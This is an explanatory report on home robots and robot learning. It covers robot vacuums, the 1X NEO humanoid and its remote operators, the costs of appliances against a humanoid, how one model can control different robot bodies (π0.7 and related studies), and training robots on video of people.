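iRobot began selling the Roomba in 2002 for about $200. It was a low disc that fitted under beds and sofas. A round robot with a driven wheel on each side can turn on the spot without its edge sweeping through any new space, so it can usually get out of a corner that it has driven into. A sprung bumper detects walls and furniture. *Cliff sensors* shine infrared light at the floor, and the robot backs away when too little light returns, which keeps it from falling down the stairs.

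Early Roombas had no map. They drove until they hit something, turned and set off again, with some spirals and wall-following mixed in. Suppose a robot cleans a strip of width *w* at speed *v* in a room of area *A*. In perfect rows it would finish in a time *T* = *A*/*vw*. If it wanders at random instead, the share of the floor that it has missed after a time *t* is roughly

e^(−*t*/*T*).

A robot that cleans a 20-centimetre strip at 30 centimetres a second could cover an 18-square-metre room in five minutes if its path never overlapped. If it wandered at random, it would miss 37 percent of the floor in five minutes but only 5 percent in fifteen. The extra ten minutes hardly matter if the owner is out. Later models use cameras or lidar to build a map, so they can clean in rows, return to a dock to charge and continue where they stopped.

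Vacuuming suits a robot unusually well. The floor is flat, the robot doesn't have to grasp the dirt, and it can return the next day to any spot it missed. Because the robot costs little to run, someone who vacuums once a week can have it vacuum daily.

Premium robot vacuums such as the Roborock S8 MaxV cost around $1,400 (DroneXL, 2025), and the drone maker DJI sells its ROMO vacuum for €1,299 to €1,899. Most buyers pay much less. Rivière and Denain (2026) put the combined market for cleaning and lawn-mowing robots at $10 billion in *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for the research group Epoch AI. If consumers buy twenty to thirty million of these robots a year, the average price is roughly $330 to $500.

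iRobot did not keep its lead. Chinese companies, including Roborock, sold vacuums with lidar maps and self-emptying docks, often for less than a comparable Roomba. Amazon agreed to buy iRobot for $1.7 billion in 2022 but gave up in January 2024, after European regulators objected. In December 2025 iRobot filed for bankruptcy under a plan that handed it to Picea, the Chinese manufacturer that built its vacuums. The specialised machine was a success, but the company that made it popular was not, because rivals could copy the basic design and buy similar sensors, motors and batteries.

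Some makers have tried to give the vacuum a second job. In 2025 Roborock put a small folding arm on a vacuum, the Saros Z70, to move socks and other light objects out of its way. The robot cost about $2,600 at launch, and its arm could lift 300 grams, enough for a sock or a light slipper but not for a wet towel or most shoes. With a stronger arm and a heavier base, the robot might not fit under the sofa.

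### NEO and its remote operators

The best-known humanoid on sale to households is NEO, a walking robot from the American company 1X. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month for at least six months. NEO is 5 feet 5 inches tall and weighs just under 66 pounds (30 kilograms), according to Notebookcheck's *1X NEO*. At that weight, it would do less damage in a fall than a heavier humanoid built to lift car parts. Merritt (2025) reports in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* that NEO has a soft body, moves slowly and runs for four hours on a charge.

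1X took orders for its humanoid, NEO, in October 2025 and promised deliveries in 2026. *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) still described NEO as "upcoming" on 3 November 2026, though 1X's chief executive had promised that robots would reach homes before the end of the year.

According to The Robot Report, NEO should be able from the first day to open the door to guests, fetch things and turn off the lights. For chores it hasn't learned, the owner can book a 1X employee to steer it remotely, which also produces training data. Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for Neo Home Robot* reports that operators would do most tasks at launch. It also summarises a Wall Street Journal test from that time, in which the robot was slow, made mistakes and did nothing autonomously.

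1X has since improved the robot. The company says in a press release that its new model lets NEO generate and carry out actions in "countless scenarios". NEO also has new tendon-driven hands that resist water, sense touch and control their force. But in July, Vargas (2026) judged in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO still needed reliable autonomy to handle everyday chores. In October the Russian magazine Computerra described it as controlled by an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset.

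1X can't rely on remote operators permanently at this price. The subscription brings in about $115 a week. If an operator costs $20 an hour (an invented figure), that covers less than six hours of work, with nothing left for the robot, repairs or support. An operator steering a slow robot might need all of that time to do chores that would take a person two or three hours. 1X therefore needs NEO to learn to do most of its work without an operator, or customers to book operators rarely.

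In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg recommends instead that a company first engineer a robot that does one job well enough for people to buy, then collect data while it works. His examples are Waymo's cars and Ambi Robotics' package-sorting robots. Remote operation lets 1X sell a robot before it can do the job on its own, but customers have to accept a stranger looking around their home through its cameras. 1X says that owners can mark areas that NEO will never enter and that it can blur people's faces.

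NEO doesn't need a body for some of what it does. Koetsier describes a video in which a defective NEO head starts a film on the television when asked. He points out that the head has the cameras, microphones, speakers and internet connection of a good smart display. A cheap smart speaker can also turn off the lights, so NEO has to be good with its hands to be worth $20,000.

### What home robots can do without help

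Rivière and Denain graded six household tasks in February 2026, using published demonstrations and deployments of any kind of robot. They ran no tests of their own.

| Task | Grade | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in the laboratory | Commercial use on a full range of clothes |
| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in the laboratory | Reliable success at the first attempt |
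| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits | One robot that does the dishes, the storage and the surfaces |
| Taking out the rubbish | Significant limits | Removing the bag from an indoor bin and closing it |
| Watering plants | Significant limits | Pouring without spills, and any test on new plants |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research | Pasta, salad and learning new recipes |

Figure gave the most complete dishwasher demonstration. Its humanoid, which Rivière and Denain price at $130,000, loaded and unloaded glasses, bowls and plates, added detergent and started the machine, working roughly 40 percent slower than a person. It did not handle cutlery, and Figure did not show it working in an unfamiliar kitchen.

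Robots on wheels are competing for the same chores. Galaxea's R1 Lite, which has two arms and costs $40,000, followed 78 percent of its instructions in a bed-making test in a controlled room. Sunday, a Californian company that investors have valued at $1.15 billion, has shown its robot handling cutlery and says the robot works in houses it has never seen, but it was at least four times slower than a person. Loki Robotics has run a one-armed wheeled robot on campuses and in offices for more than six months. The robot can carry a rubbish bag out of a building by lift, at about a tenth of human speed. It can't close the bag, and remote operators handled many of the unusual situations.

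Wheels are more of a handicap in a house than in a factory, because many houses have stairs. But according to Friedman, owners may become attached to a robot that looks like a person and keep repairing it after it is no longer worth the money.

Benjie Holson, the colleague of Brooks who estimated the precision of learned robots, devised the best outside test of household skill. He set fifteen challenges, from opening a door with a round knob to buttoning a dress shirt and hanging it up. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he expected robots to take years to complete them. Within months Physical Intelligence, a company that trains robot models, had completed eleven, including washing windows and spreading peanut butter.

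That is remarkable progress, but a robot can complete a challenge once and still be unreliable. Rivière and Denain put the company's average success rate on these tasks at around 52 percent, with less than nine hours of special training data for most of them. Real chores also have many steps. In *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X’s NEO humanoid*, Crowe (2025) writes that laundry involves emptying pockets, treating stains, sorting, washing, drying, folding and putting clothes away, and that he had never seen a humanoid do all of it. A robot that succeeds at each of those seven steps 95 percent of the time finishes about 70 percent of loads without a mistake. At 52 percent a step, it finishes about one load in a hundred. Retrying can fix some mistakes, such as dropping a sock, but not others, such as leaving a pen in a pocket during the wash.

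These limits are changing quickly. Goldberg said in May 2026 that humanoids couldn't chop vegetables. By October, ABC News' *Meet Taku* (2026) was reporting on a robot whose maker says it can chop vegetables, load washing machines and fold towels.

### Three appliances or one humanoid

A household that wants less housework can buy appliances or a humanoid. This table uses the prices given above for the robot vacuum and NEO, and round figures for ordinary models of the other two.

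| Machine | Price | Work it does alone | Work left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishwasher | $800 | Washing and drying dishes | Scraping, loading, unloading, putting away |
| Washing machine | $800 | Washing and spinning clothes | Collecting, sorting, loading, drying, folding, putting away |
| Robot vacuum | $1,400 | Cleaning open floor | Picking up clutter, cleaning stairs |
| All three | $3,000 | | |
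| NEO | $20,000 | Opening doors, fetching, turning off lights | Chores it hasn't learned, which an operator can do |

Even a much better humanoid would not replace the appliances. Suppose the three machines save ten hours of manual work a week, and the remaining jobs take a person seven: fifteen minutes a day for the dishwasher, twenty minutes a day of tidying and three hours a week of laundry. Rivière and Denain found household robots to be two to ten times slower than people. A humanoid five times slower would need 35 hours a week for the remaining jobs, or five hours a day, which NEO could manage with one recharge. Without the appliances, it would need 85 hours a week, or about twelve a day. For $3,000, the appliances save 50 hours of robot time a week, and they probably wash better too.

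The humanoid therefore has to justify its price by doing the remaining jobs. Over five years, seven hours a week come to 1,820 hours. If NEO did all that work unaided, it would cost about $11 for each hour saved, before electricity and repairs. Renting it would cost about $16 an hour. If it did only half the work, these figures would rise to about $22 and $33, and many families could hire a person for that. Rivière and Denain think that a robot able to fold laundry and clean with more than 90 percent reliability would find a large market at around $20,000. The calculation supports them, provided the owner doesn't spend the saved time supervising the robot.

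Like the vacuum, a humanoid can work slowly while its owner is out, so speed matters less than the range of situations it can handle. Rivière and Denain point out that a factory can be kept the same to suit its robots, but a family buys new pans and moves the furniture, and nobody wants to retrain a robot each time.

Specialised machines have done badly at the remaining household jobs. The Japanese company Seven Dreamers developed a laundry-folding machine the size of a wardrobe and went bankrupt in 2019. Somebody would still have had to carry the clothes to the machine and put them away. Specialised folding robots can work where there is enough to fold. DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial customers in three months, and 99 percent of them passed inspection. But a family has a few towels, mixed with jeans, baby clothes and a fitted sheet, which belong in different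 cupboards. A robot that can fold and put away all of that already has most of the abilities it needs to tidy a bedroom or empty a dishwasher.

Households could also share a robot. In *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, Frandino (2026) reports on a San Francisco company that is betting on humanoids to provide a home-cleaning service. A $20,000 robot shared by ten homes would cost $2,000 per home, about as much as an expensive robot vacuum. But somebody has to take the robot from house to house and help when it gets stuck, and until it can work unattended, that person could clean faster than the robot.

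## One model for many robot bodies: π0.7 and cross-embodiment learning

People usually have to steer a robot through folding shirts many times before it can do the job by itself. If the resulting policy works on only one type of robot, they have to repeat those hours of teleoperation for every new body, which gives companies a strong reason to settle on a single body. That reason weakens if one trained model can control many bodies. ROS already lets different robots share drivers and path planners, but skills such as folding have mostly not transferred from one robot to another.

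### Why a policy runs on only one robot

Camera positions differ from robot to robot. If the training robot's camera stood on a post to its left, the policy learned how far to move the gripper for a given distance between gripper and cup in that view. The same distance in a view from above requires a different movement. A different gripper or arm colour also changes every image.

The joint angles needed to reach the same point also differ between arms. A policy trained on the flat arm with links of 40 and 30 centimetres reaches a cup 40 centimetres along and 30 up by setting its joints to 0° and 90°. On the arm with two 50-centimetre links, the same angles miss the cup by about 22 centimetres. A ROS planner would read the new lengths from the description file, but the policy learned the old lengths as part of the skill, so there is no file to update.

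Robots also differ in the commands they take. Some need joint angles, and others need a position for the hand. Some take 50 commands a second and others 20, so a gesture made of 50 commands would last one second on the faster robot and two and a half seconds on the slower one.

These differences can make a policy useless on a new robot. In *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer*, Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2026) tested two tasks from BRIDGE, a public collection of robot recordings, on other robots in two new settings. The policies never succeeded when BRIDGE was their only source of examples from other robots.

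### Fitting one model to different bodies

The simplest remedy is *padding*, which makes all commands the same length. Suzuki, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Morphology into Transformers for Cross-Robot Policy Learning*, trained one policy on two arms, one that needs eight numbers per command and one that needs six. With padding, the second arm's numbers fill the first six places, and its controller ignores the zeros in the last two. But the fourth number might bend the elbow on one arm and turn the wrist on the other, so the model still has to work out which robot it is controlling, from the images or from a label added to its input.

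Giving each robot its own small output layer, called an *action head*, avoids mixing up the joints. The robots share the rest of the network, which turns the images and instruction into a long list of internal numbers. The action head then turns that list into commands for its robot. CrossFormer, a model from 2024, controls single arms, four-legged robots and small drones in this way. However, a new robot needs a new head, which must be trained on data from that robot.

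Engineers can also make the policy command the hand instead of the joints. The policy outputs where the gripper should go, and a conventional program on each robot calculates the joint angles. For the flat arm, the second joint's angle comes from

cos *θ*₂ = (*x*² + *y*² − *l*₁² − *l*₂²) / 2*l*₁*l*₂.

To reach the cup at 40 and 30 centimetres, the arm with two 50-centimetre links needs *θ*₂ = 120° and *θ*₁ of about −23°. Both arms now reach the cup, but with their hands at slightly different angles. A real arm with six joints can match the angle as well.

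The same hand movement can still have different effects on different robots. In *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, a survey from Japan's AIST research institute, Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026) point out that a different gripper or mobile base changes how a robot touches an object and recovers from an error. Lifting a cup takes a different grasp with two fingers than with five.

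Shared commands work better for navigation, because almost any mobile robot can follow a speed and a direction. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026), a review of 232 works, describes GNM, a navigation policy trained on six platforms, including wheeled, four-legged and flying robots. GNM also steered robots that were not in its training data. Each robot's own controller turned the commands into wheel turns, steps or propeller speeds.

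Models can learn what different robots' movements have in common. In *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations*, Sridhar, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the path the robot's hand would take across the camera image, as well as its commands. The path for putting a mug in a sink looks much the same whichever arm carries it. In simulation, they trained on three arms and then added 50 demonstrations per task from a new one. Predicting hand paths generally helped more than predicting boxes around objects or short descriptions such as "move left and down". But when the new arm also had an unfamiliar gripper, the models performed well below one trained on that robot.

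### Describing the body to the model

A model can also receive a description of the body as input. Suzuki and colleagues started with π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, and gave it each joint's type, axis, limits and friction, along with a map of which joints connect. In simulated tests on a Panda, a common research arm, their full method raised the average success rate from 19.7 to 47.4 percent.

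More than half of the gain came from the simpler step of giving the network a separate unit of input for each joint, which raised success to 36.0 percent without any description of the body. The full method also lowered success on one of the three tasks, from 18.3 percent with the original to 5.7 percent. Because the researchers trained and tested on the same arm, these figures measure better control of one robot, not transfer to another.

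He and Xu report a negative result for networks whose structure copies the body, so that information passes only between connected parts, for example from wrist to forearm to elbow. In 2021 Kurin and colleagues compared these networks with one in which every limb can get information directly from every other limb. The unrestricted network did as well or better, which they attributed to the number of steps information needed to cross the body in the other networks. A robot that treads on a pebble with its left foot may need to swing its right arm at once, but in a network that copies the body, the signal must first pass through many joints.

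Suzuki and colleagues' results agree with this. When they let each joint exchange information only with its neighbours, the success rate fell from 36.0 to 30.1 percent. When they alternated restricted and unrestricted layers, it was 36.9 percent, about the same as with no restriction. Giving the network a description of the body can help, but forcing it to follow the body's layout can lower its success rate.

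### Changing the recordings

Some researchers change the training data instead of the model. In *OXE-AugE*, Ji, Polavaram and colleagues (2025) erase the robot from each video frame and fill in the background. They then replay the same hand path with a simulation of another robot and paint that robot into the frame. With nine robots, they produced more than 4.4 million recordings. Further training on these recordings raised the success rates of two well-known models by 24 to 45 percent on arm and gripper combinations the models had not seen.

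The method assumes that the grippers are alike enough to use the same strategy. The edited recording also shows the painted robot succeeding even where a real one might drop the object. *CEI* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further by translating recordings between a two-fingered gripper and a five-fingered hand. It marks points on the finger pads and the direction each one faces. A program then searches for joint angles that put the hand's pads where the gripper's pads were.

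They replayed the translated movements in simulation on sixteen combinations of arm and hand. On average, the robots opened a drawer in 94 percent of attempts, picked up a cube in 59 percent and stacked one cube on another in 28 percent. The translation matches finger positions but does not account for slipping, which matters more in tasks with more contact.

### Open X-Embodiment

Open X-Embodiment, released in 2023, combined more than 60 datasets from 22 kinds of robot, about a million recordings. On the smaller datasets, a model trained on the combined data beat models that specialised in one robot. This suggests that data from one robot can help another.

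The pool was less varied than it looked. Ji and colleagues calculate that four types of robot account for more than 85 percent of its real recordings. Nearly all the robots have two-fingered grippers. Models trained on the pool usually need further training before they can control a new robot, even one similar to those in the data.

Adding data can make a policy worse. He and Xu describe research in which each dataset came from its own narrow setting, and the policy learned to recognise the dataset instead of the task. For example, a robot could learn to pick up a block whenever it sees a wooden table, regardless of its instructions. In another experiment, changing only how much each dataset counted in training improved results by more than 40 percent over equal weighting.

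### How π0.7 uses mixed data

Physical Intelligence released π0.7 in April 2026. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe it as a VLA with about five billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. About four billion belong to a model that Google pretrained on images and text, and 860 million to a second network that generates movements. π0.7 produces 50 commands at a time, and the robot carries out the first 15 or 25 before the model produces a new set.

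The training data comes from many robots, public datasets and video of people. Unusually, it also includes failures, clumsy demonstrations and recorded attempts by earlier models. Ordinary training would blend these together. For example, if half the operators steer around a cup on the left and half on the right, a policy that averages their paths would hit the cup.

Physical Intelligence deals with this by describing each recording in detail. The prompt gives the overall task and the current step, such as "pick up the peeler". It also gives the speed of the recording, a quality score from 1 to 5, whether the robot made a mistake, and whether the commands are for the joints or the hand. The model therefore learns what both clumsy and good folding look like. When the robot performs a task, the prompt specifies a quality of 5, no mistakes and a fairly high speed.

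To test the labels, the company trained eight models on the best 30 percent, 50 percent, 80 percent or all of its laundry recordings, with and without the labels for each amount. The models trained with labels kept improving as the dataset grew, but adding poorer recordings could make the models trained without labels worse.

Prompts can also include pictures. A separate image-generating model draws what the robot's cameras should see after the next step, and π0.7 works out the movements that would lead there. A picture can show how the gripper should hold the cloth, which is hard to put into words. The system draws new pictures every four seconds, or sooner if the step changes. Generating each set takes 1.25 seconds on four NVIDIA data-centre chips, and π0.7 runs on another, so the full system needs expensive computing hardware.

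The same model did about as well as specialised models that the company had trained separately to make espresso, fold laundry and build boxes. It learned partly from recordings of those models' attempts. So far, this is an example of a general model combining the skills of specialised ones, which the company still had to train first.

### From setting a table to folding a shirt

Ai and colleagues tested transfer by having robots do tasks for which the training data came only from other kinds of robot. The tests became harder as the robots became less alike.

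The easiest task was setting a table. The examples came from several types of robot, and the company ran the test on a small robot with two fixed arms. π0.7 and two earlier models all did well.

Next, the small robot had to put a bag in a backpack and nest plastic food containers. All the examples came from a robot with two UR5e industrial arms, which are much longer and heavier than the small robot's. π0.5 did badly on these tasks, while π0.6 and π0.7 did well.

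The company then went in the other direction, from the small two-armed robot to a single UR5e, which had to put shirts into a grocery bag. Operators of the small robot had held the bag open with one arm and inserted the shirt with the other. The tall UR5e could reach in from above, and π0.7 did the job with one arm. It did much better on this task than the older models, and it could not have succeeded by copying the operators' movements.

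Folding was the hardest test. Most of the folding examples came from the small two-armed robots, and none came from the robot with two UR5e arms. Operators of the small robots often tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e arms, π0.7 instead gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits those arms better. With generated pictures in its prompt, it folded T-shirts successfully in 80 percent of attempts.

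For comparison, the company asked ten of its most experienced operators to fold shirts by steering the same robot. They averaged 375 hours of teleoperation experience but had never folded a shirt with this robot. Each made three attempts without practising, and they succeeded 80.6 percent of the time. On a score that gives credit for partial folds, they did slightly better than the model, with 90.9 percent against its 85.6.

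The two success rates are too close to tell apart with so few attempts. In thirty trials, one more folded shirt would have moved the operators' figure by about three points. The operators would probably have improved with practice, and they could fold far better with their own hands. The comparison suggests that the model transferred the skill about as well as experts could at their first attempt on a robot that is awkward to steer.

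The model's training data already included the UR5e arms, which supplied the backpack and container examples. The data also included folding by other robots, so only the combination was new. This is useful because a company could teach a skill on light, cheap arms and then use it on industrial ones that are harder to teleoperate. A robot that the model had never controlled would be a harder test.

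All the robots also had grippers with two parallel jaws, and none of them walked. Among robots like these, the results weaken the argument for a single body, because a buyer could choose a small arm or a large one and keep much of the skill. The results don't yet show how much a humanoid with five-fingered hands could learn from gripper data.

Surprisingly, the company's earlier models had not transferred clearly better when they commanded the hand instead of the joints, so the company used joint commands in these tests. The arms all have six joints, which may be part of the reason.

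Transferred skills are also less reliable. Ai and colleagues report that success rates often exceed 90 percent on tasks in the training data, but are 60 to 80 percent on new tasks and new combinations of task and robot. A factory would need to train the model further to close that gap.

### Variety or matched examples

π0.7 relies on a large, varied dataset with good labels. Yang and colleagues tested whether a smaller amount of carefully chosen data could do the same work. They gave π0.5 further training with 50 demonstrations from the new robot and a fixed amount of data from others. Then they compared two ways of choosing the other robots' data: making it more varied, or matching it to the new robot's.

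In a matched pair, two robots do the same task with the same objects in the same places. A program lines up the two recordings in time using the hand's position and its distance from the object. This matches the moments when each gripper is five centimetres from the cup, even if one robot moves twice as fast.

Variety helped with differences in what the cameras see. Adding more camera positions and more kinds of kitchen steadily raised success, by an average of 17 percent. Variety hardly helped with differences in the robot's body, where adding more arms and grippers without matching the examples raised success only from 42 to 44 percent. Matching the examples made an average difference of 23 percent.

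On real robots, adding matched pairs to public data raised success rates by about 22.5 percent compared with public data alone. In the BRIDGE tests, where the policies had always failed, they now put a toy strawberry in a pot in up to 75 percent of attempts and stacked one block on another in up to 65 percent. Both figures come from a toy kitchen, and success was lower on an ordinary wooden table. All the real-robot tests took place in two buildings, so it is still unknown how much matched data a company would need for homes or factories.

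Both studies use some data from the new robot. In Yang and colleagues' set-up, it supplies a few demonstrations of other tasks or scenes, and π0.7 had trained on the UR5e arms doing other jobs. π0.7's result therefore does not necessarily contradict Yang and colleagues' view that transfer with no data from the new robot is "impractically difficult". Physical Intelligence's dataset may also contain many unplanned near-matches, because several of its robots do the same tasks. If so, deliberately matching demonstrations could provide some of the benefit of the company's scale with less data, though it still requires two robots and the same objects in one place.

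### The work that remains on each robot

In Domae and colleagues' survey of the embodiment gap, three researchers sorted 21 groups of methods by what they share between robots and where the main work remains. Goals, plans and the ability to recognise objects are easiest to share because they depend least on the body, but for the same reason they leave the most work to do. For example, the instruction "pick up the cup" can apply to every robot, but it doesn't specify how any of them should move.

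Methods that share movements get closer to a working robot, but someone still has to align the commands with the robot's controller and cameras, and then control contact, such as gripping an object firmly enough without crushing it. The three researchers agreed on what was shared for 16 of the 21 groups, but on where the main work remained for only 10. Most of their disagreements were about whether the problem was aligning the commands or controlling contact, either of which could cause a robot to drop a cup.

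Domae and colleagues placed none of the groups under safe stopping and recovery. They conclude that this problem is not yet a central aim of research on shared models, not that researchers have solved it. It matters a lot when choosing a robot body, because a walking humanoid can't stop as safely as an arm can.

A success rate leaves out much of this work. Two models might both reach 90 percent on a new arm, one after an afternoon of camera calibration and the other after 500 new three-minute demonstrations, or 25 hours of teleoperation. Domae and colleagues want researchers to report such work alongside their results, which would let a buyer compare how much work each model needs to change bodies.

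He and Xu's review gives another reason for caution. They graded one claim about transfer in each of 185 papers. In 145 of them, the comparison isolated what the researchers said had transferred. Only 15 of those 145 also reported how much results varied between runs, and He and Xu found no independent replication of any of the claims.

### Walking on a thousand bodies

For walking, training on a variety of bodies does seem to help. He and Xu describe a 2025 study led by Bo Ai, who also worked on π0.7. The researchers trained controllers on about a thousand simulated robots with different proportions and found that training on more bodies made the controllers work better on new ones. One controller also worked, without further training, on two real Unitree robots it had not trained on, the four-legged Go2 and the humanoid H1.

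Yang and colleagues found the opposite for robot arms, but they used only a few. A program can generate a thousand simulated robot bodies, more than anyone could build. Simulation results are also more informative about walking than about handling objects, because simulators still model cloth, soft objects and touch poorly.

The walking result is also limited, because nearly all the tests were in simulation and the two real robots used the same convention for motor commands. Still, it suggests that someone who changes a robot's legs may not have to train it to walk from scratch.

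### Can a language model be the planner?

Planning depends less on the body than walking or gripping does. "Take the plate off the counter and put it on the stove" is the same plan for a humanoid and for an arm on wheels. General language models can write such plans, and robot makers have begun to use the models this way. Epoch AI reports that Figure has connected its robots to OpenAI's models, and that Musk has described Grok, his company's language model, as the future coordinator for Optimus.

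The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) has introduced a test in which general language models control a simulated Unitree G1 in ten household and industrial tasks. How well a model can control a robot depends heavily on what connects it to the motors. *Claude plays robotics*, a July study by Berman, Ilie and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), compared several kinds of connection. When the models controlled the G1's joints directly, none could get it up from the floor, even with the simulation paused while they generated their commands. In real time they would also have been far too slow, because controlling the joints takes about 83 commands a second and the models could manage fewer than one every two seconds.

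They did much better when a pretrained controller handled the movements. On a good run, a general model could steer a four-legged robot through a maze or get an arm to move a plate from a counter to a stove. When models moved the arm directly, the best one completed only 5.5 percent of its kitchen tasks. But a pretrained VLA controlling an arm did better alone than with a language model supervising it, although the best supervisors came close and could help with tasks that the VLA couldn't do alone.

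These results are good evidence that a general model can choose sensible actions for a robot, but not that it could replace the controller that keeps a humanoid upright. A company that switched from a humanoid to a wheeled robot could probably keep its planner but would need a different controller.

The table sorts the main problems by how far a solution for one body has carried over to others. Some may move up the table as research continues, especially recovery, which few researchers have tried to share across bodies.

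| Problem | How widely robots can share a solution | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding instructions and planning steps | Widely | General language models directed both an arm and a four-legged robot (Berman and colleagues) |
| Recognising objects | Widely | Among the easiest things to share, according to Domae and colleagues |
| Finding a way to a place | Widely | One policy steered wheeled, four-legged and flying robots (He and Xu) |
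| Walking | Among similar bodies | A policy trained on simulated bodies worked on two new legged robots (He and Xu) |
| Picking up and placing things | Among similar bodies | Transfer between small and large arms with two-jaw grippers (Ai and colleagues) |
| Folding cloth | Among similar bodies | 80% success on large arms, with examples mostly from small ones (Ai and colleagues) |
| Grasping with a different kind of hand | Partly, even for simple tasks | Simulated success fell from 94% to 28% as contact became more demanding (Wu and colleagues) |
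| Aligning commands with cameras and motors | Mostly specific to one body | Usually remains after a model is shared (Domae and colleagues) |
| Controlling force and slipping | Mostly specific to one body | Depends on the fingers, the arm and the object (Domae and colleagues) |
| Stopping safely and recovering | Specific to one body so far | Not the focus of any of the 21 groups of methods (Domae and colleagues) |

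## Learning from video of people: does a human-shaped robot have more data?

Models such as π0.7 let robots learn from one another, but robots have recorded very little activity compared with what people do with their hands every day. Video of people could supply far more examples, and a robot built like a person might be able to copy those examples most directly. Of RethinkX's four reasons for the human form, access to this data depends most on how AI learns.

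### The shortage of robot data

Language models learn from text that people had already put on the internet. According to Domae and colleagues, Ken Goldberg argued in 2025 that robotics has no similar supply because a policy needs camera images paired with movement commands. He and Xu report that 13 robots spent 17 months recording about 130,000 demonstrations to train Google's RT-1 model. That is about 19 demonstrations per robot per day.

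Text and robot recordings can be compared by how long a person would take to get through them. If a language model learns from ten trillion words (a round figure for illustration), someone reading 240 words a minute without stopping would need about 79,000 years. The robotics company PsiBot (2026) trained a model on 5,417 hours of its own robot recordings, which the same person could watch in just over seven months. The comparison is crude, since a second of video holds far more raw information than the four words read in that time, though most of it repeats the second before.

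Recording people is quicker. PsiBot added 95,472 hours of people working with bare hands or wearing a sensor glove. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by NVIDIA, used 20,854 hours of first-person video. The Chinese phone maker Xiaomi trained a robot model on more than 100,000 hours of data from handheld grippers. 杨 (2026) reports in *LiberAI发布世界动作模型Liber‑0* that the start-up LiberAI used more than 2.2 million hours, mostly internet video.

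| Data | Hours | Time to get through it without stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Robot recordings (PsiBot) | 5,417 | 7 months |
| First-person video (Zheng and colleagues) | 20,854 | 2.4 years |
| People with bare hands or gloves (PsiBot) | 95,472 | 11 years |
| Hand-held grippers (Xiaomi) | over 100,000 | over 11 years |
| Mostly internet video of people (LiberAI) | over 2.2 million | over 250 years |
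| Ten trillion words of text | | 79,000 years |

Two of the best-known humanoid makers, Figure and Tesla, are betting on this kind of data. Brooks quotes Figure's September 2025 announcement of Project Go-Big, in which the company said humanoids could learn from everyday video because their "perspectives and kinematics mirror our own". (Kinematics is how a body's joints move it.) He also quotes a press report that Tesla was moving away from motion-capture suits and teleoperation. Its workers now wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold T-shirts or pick things up.

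### From video to robot movements

A video of someone lifting a cup contains no motor commands, so engineers have to work out the equivalent commands. Zheng and colleagues do this in three steps, first using software to estimate how the camera on the person's head moved and to find 21 points on each hand, including the wrist.

The next step removes the effect of the moving head. If *W*₀ is the wrist's position and angle in the room at the start of a movement, and *W*ₜ is its position and angle at time *t*, the software records the change

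Δ*W*ₜ = *W*₀⁻¹*W*ₜ.

If the wrist moves 20 centimetres forward, the recorded change is 20 centimetres forward, regardless of where the person was looking or where the table stood. A robot can make the same movement from wherever its own hand is.

The last step, called *retargeting*, adapts the person's finger poses to the robot's hand. Robot fingers differ from human ones in length and number of joints, so a program searches for the robot joint angles that best reproduce the person's pose without bending any joint too far. The policy then learns to predict the next movement from each image, just as it would from teleoperation data.

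A robot with grippers can use part of the same information. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a Physical Intelligence study, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues tracked a person's palm, middle finger and ring finger as if they were one gripper. It is hard to tell from video how far a hand has closed around an object, so their model learned to open and close the gripper from robot data only.

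Another method is to train the model to predict future images. This needs no hand tracking, so it works on ordinary internet video. LiberAI first trained its model, Liber-0, this way, then added data from gloves and robots to connect changes in the picture to the movements that caused them.

### When video of people starts to help

Kareer and colleagues further trained π0.5, the company's earlier model, on a mixture of robot recordings and 14 hours of recordings of people doing four tasks. For each task, the human recordings included something the robot would need in the test that was missing from the robot recordings, such as a new kitchen or a new rule for sorting eggs.

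| Test | Score with robot data only | Score with human recordings added |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack in a new kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying the top of a dresser in a new home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing new kinds of object from a table | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs by colour into two cartons | 57% | 78% |

The robot learned the rule when its training included human recordings. Without them, it put eggs into the cartons at random, so its 57 percent is close to chance.

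The researchers then repeated the tests with models pretrained on different amounts of robot data. Models with no robot pretraining, or with only a quarter of the variety, got no benefit from the human recordings. The benefit was large at three-quarters and above, and it grew again when the pretraining included other types of robot. In these tests, human video helped only when the model had already learned from a large and varied robot dataset, which is a problem for a humanoid start-up that hopes to avoid the expense of collecting one.

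The robots had grippers, so none of this required a human-shaped hand. Kareer and colleagues also recorded more than seven hours of a different robot arm clearing tables. Those recordings helped about as much as the human ones, and neither was as good as data from the target robot itself.

Zheng and colleagues tested harder finger tasks on a wheeled humanoid with 22-joint hands. The robot had to roll up a shirt, separate one card from a tight deck, pick up fruit with tongs, unscrew a bottle cap, and move liquid between tubes with a syringe. Each task had 100 teleoperated demonstrations, except the shirt, which had 20. The average score, which gives credit for partial success, rose from 0.30 to 0.71 as the researchers increased the human video from 1,000 to 20,000 hours.

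The model's error in predicting human hand movements fell in a regular way as the data grew. They fitted the formula

*L* = 0.024 − 0.003 ln *D*,

where *L* is the error and *D* the amount of video. They describe *D* as a number of hours, but the error would then be negative above about 3,000 hours, so *D* must be in thousands. The error is then 0.024 at 1,000 hours and 0.015 at 20,000. Every doubling of the data removes about 0.002, so each equal improvement takes twice as much video as the last. The formula would reach zero at about three million hours, so the trend has to flatten before then.

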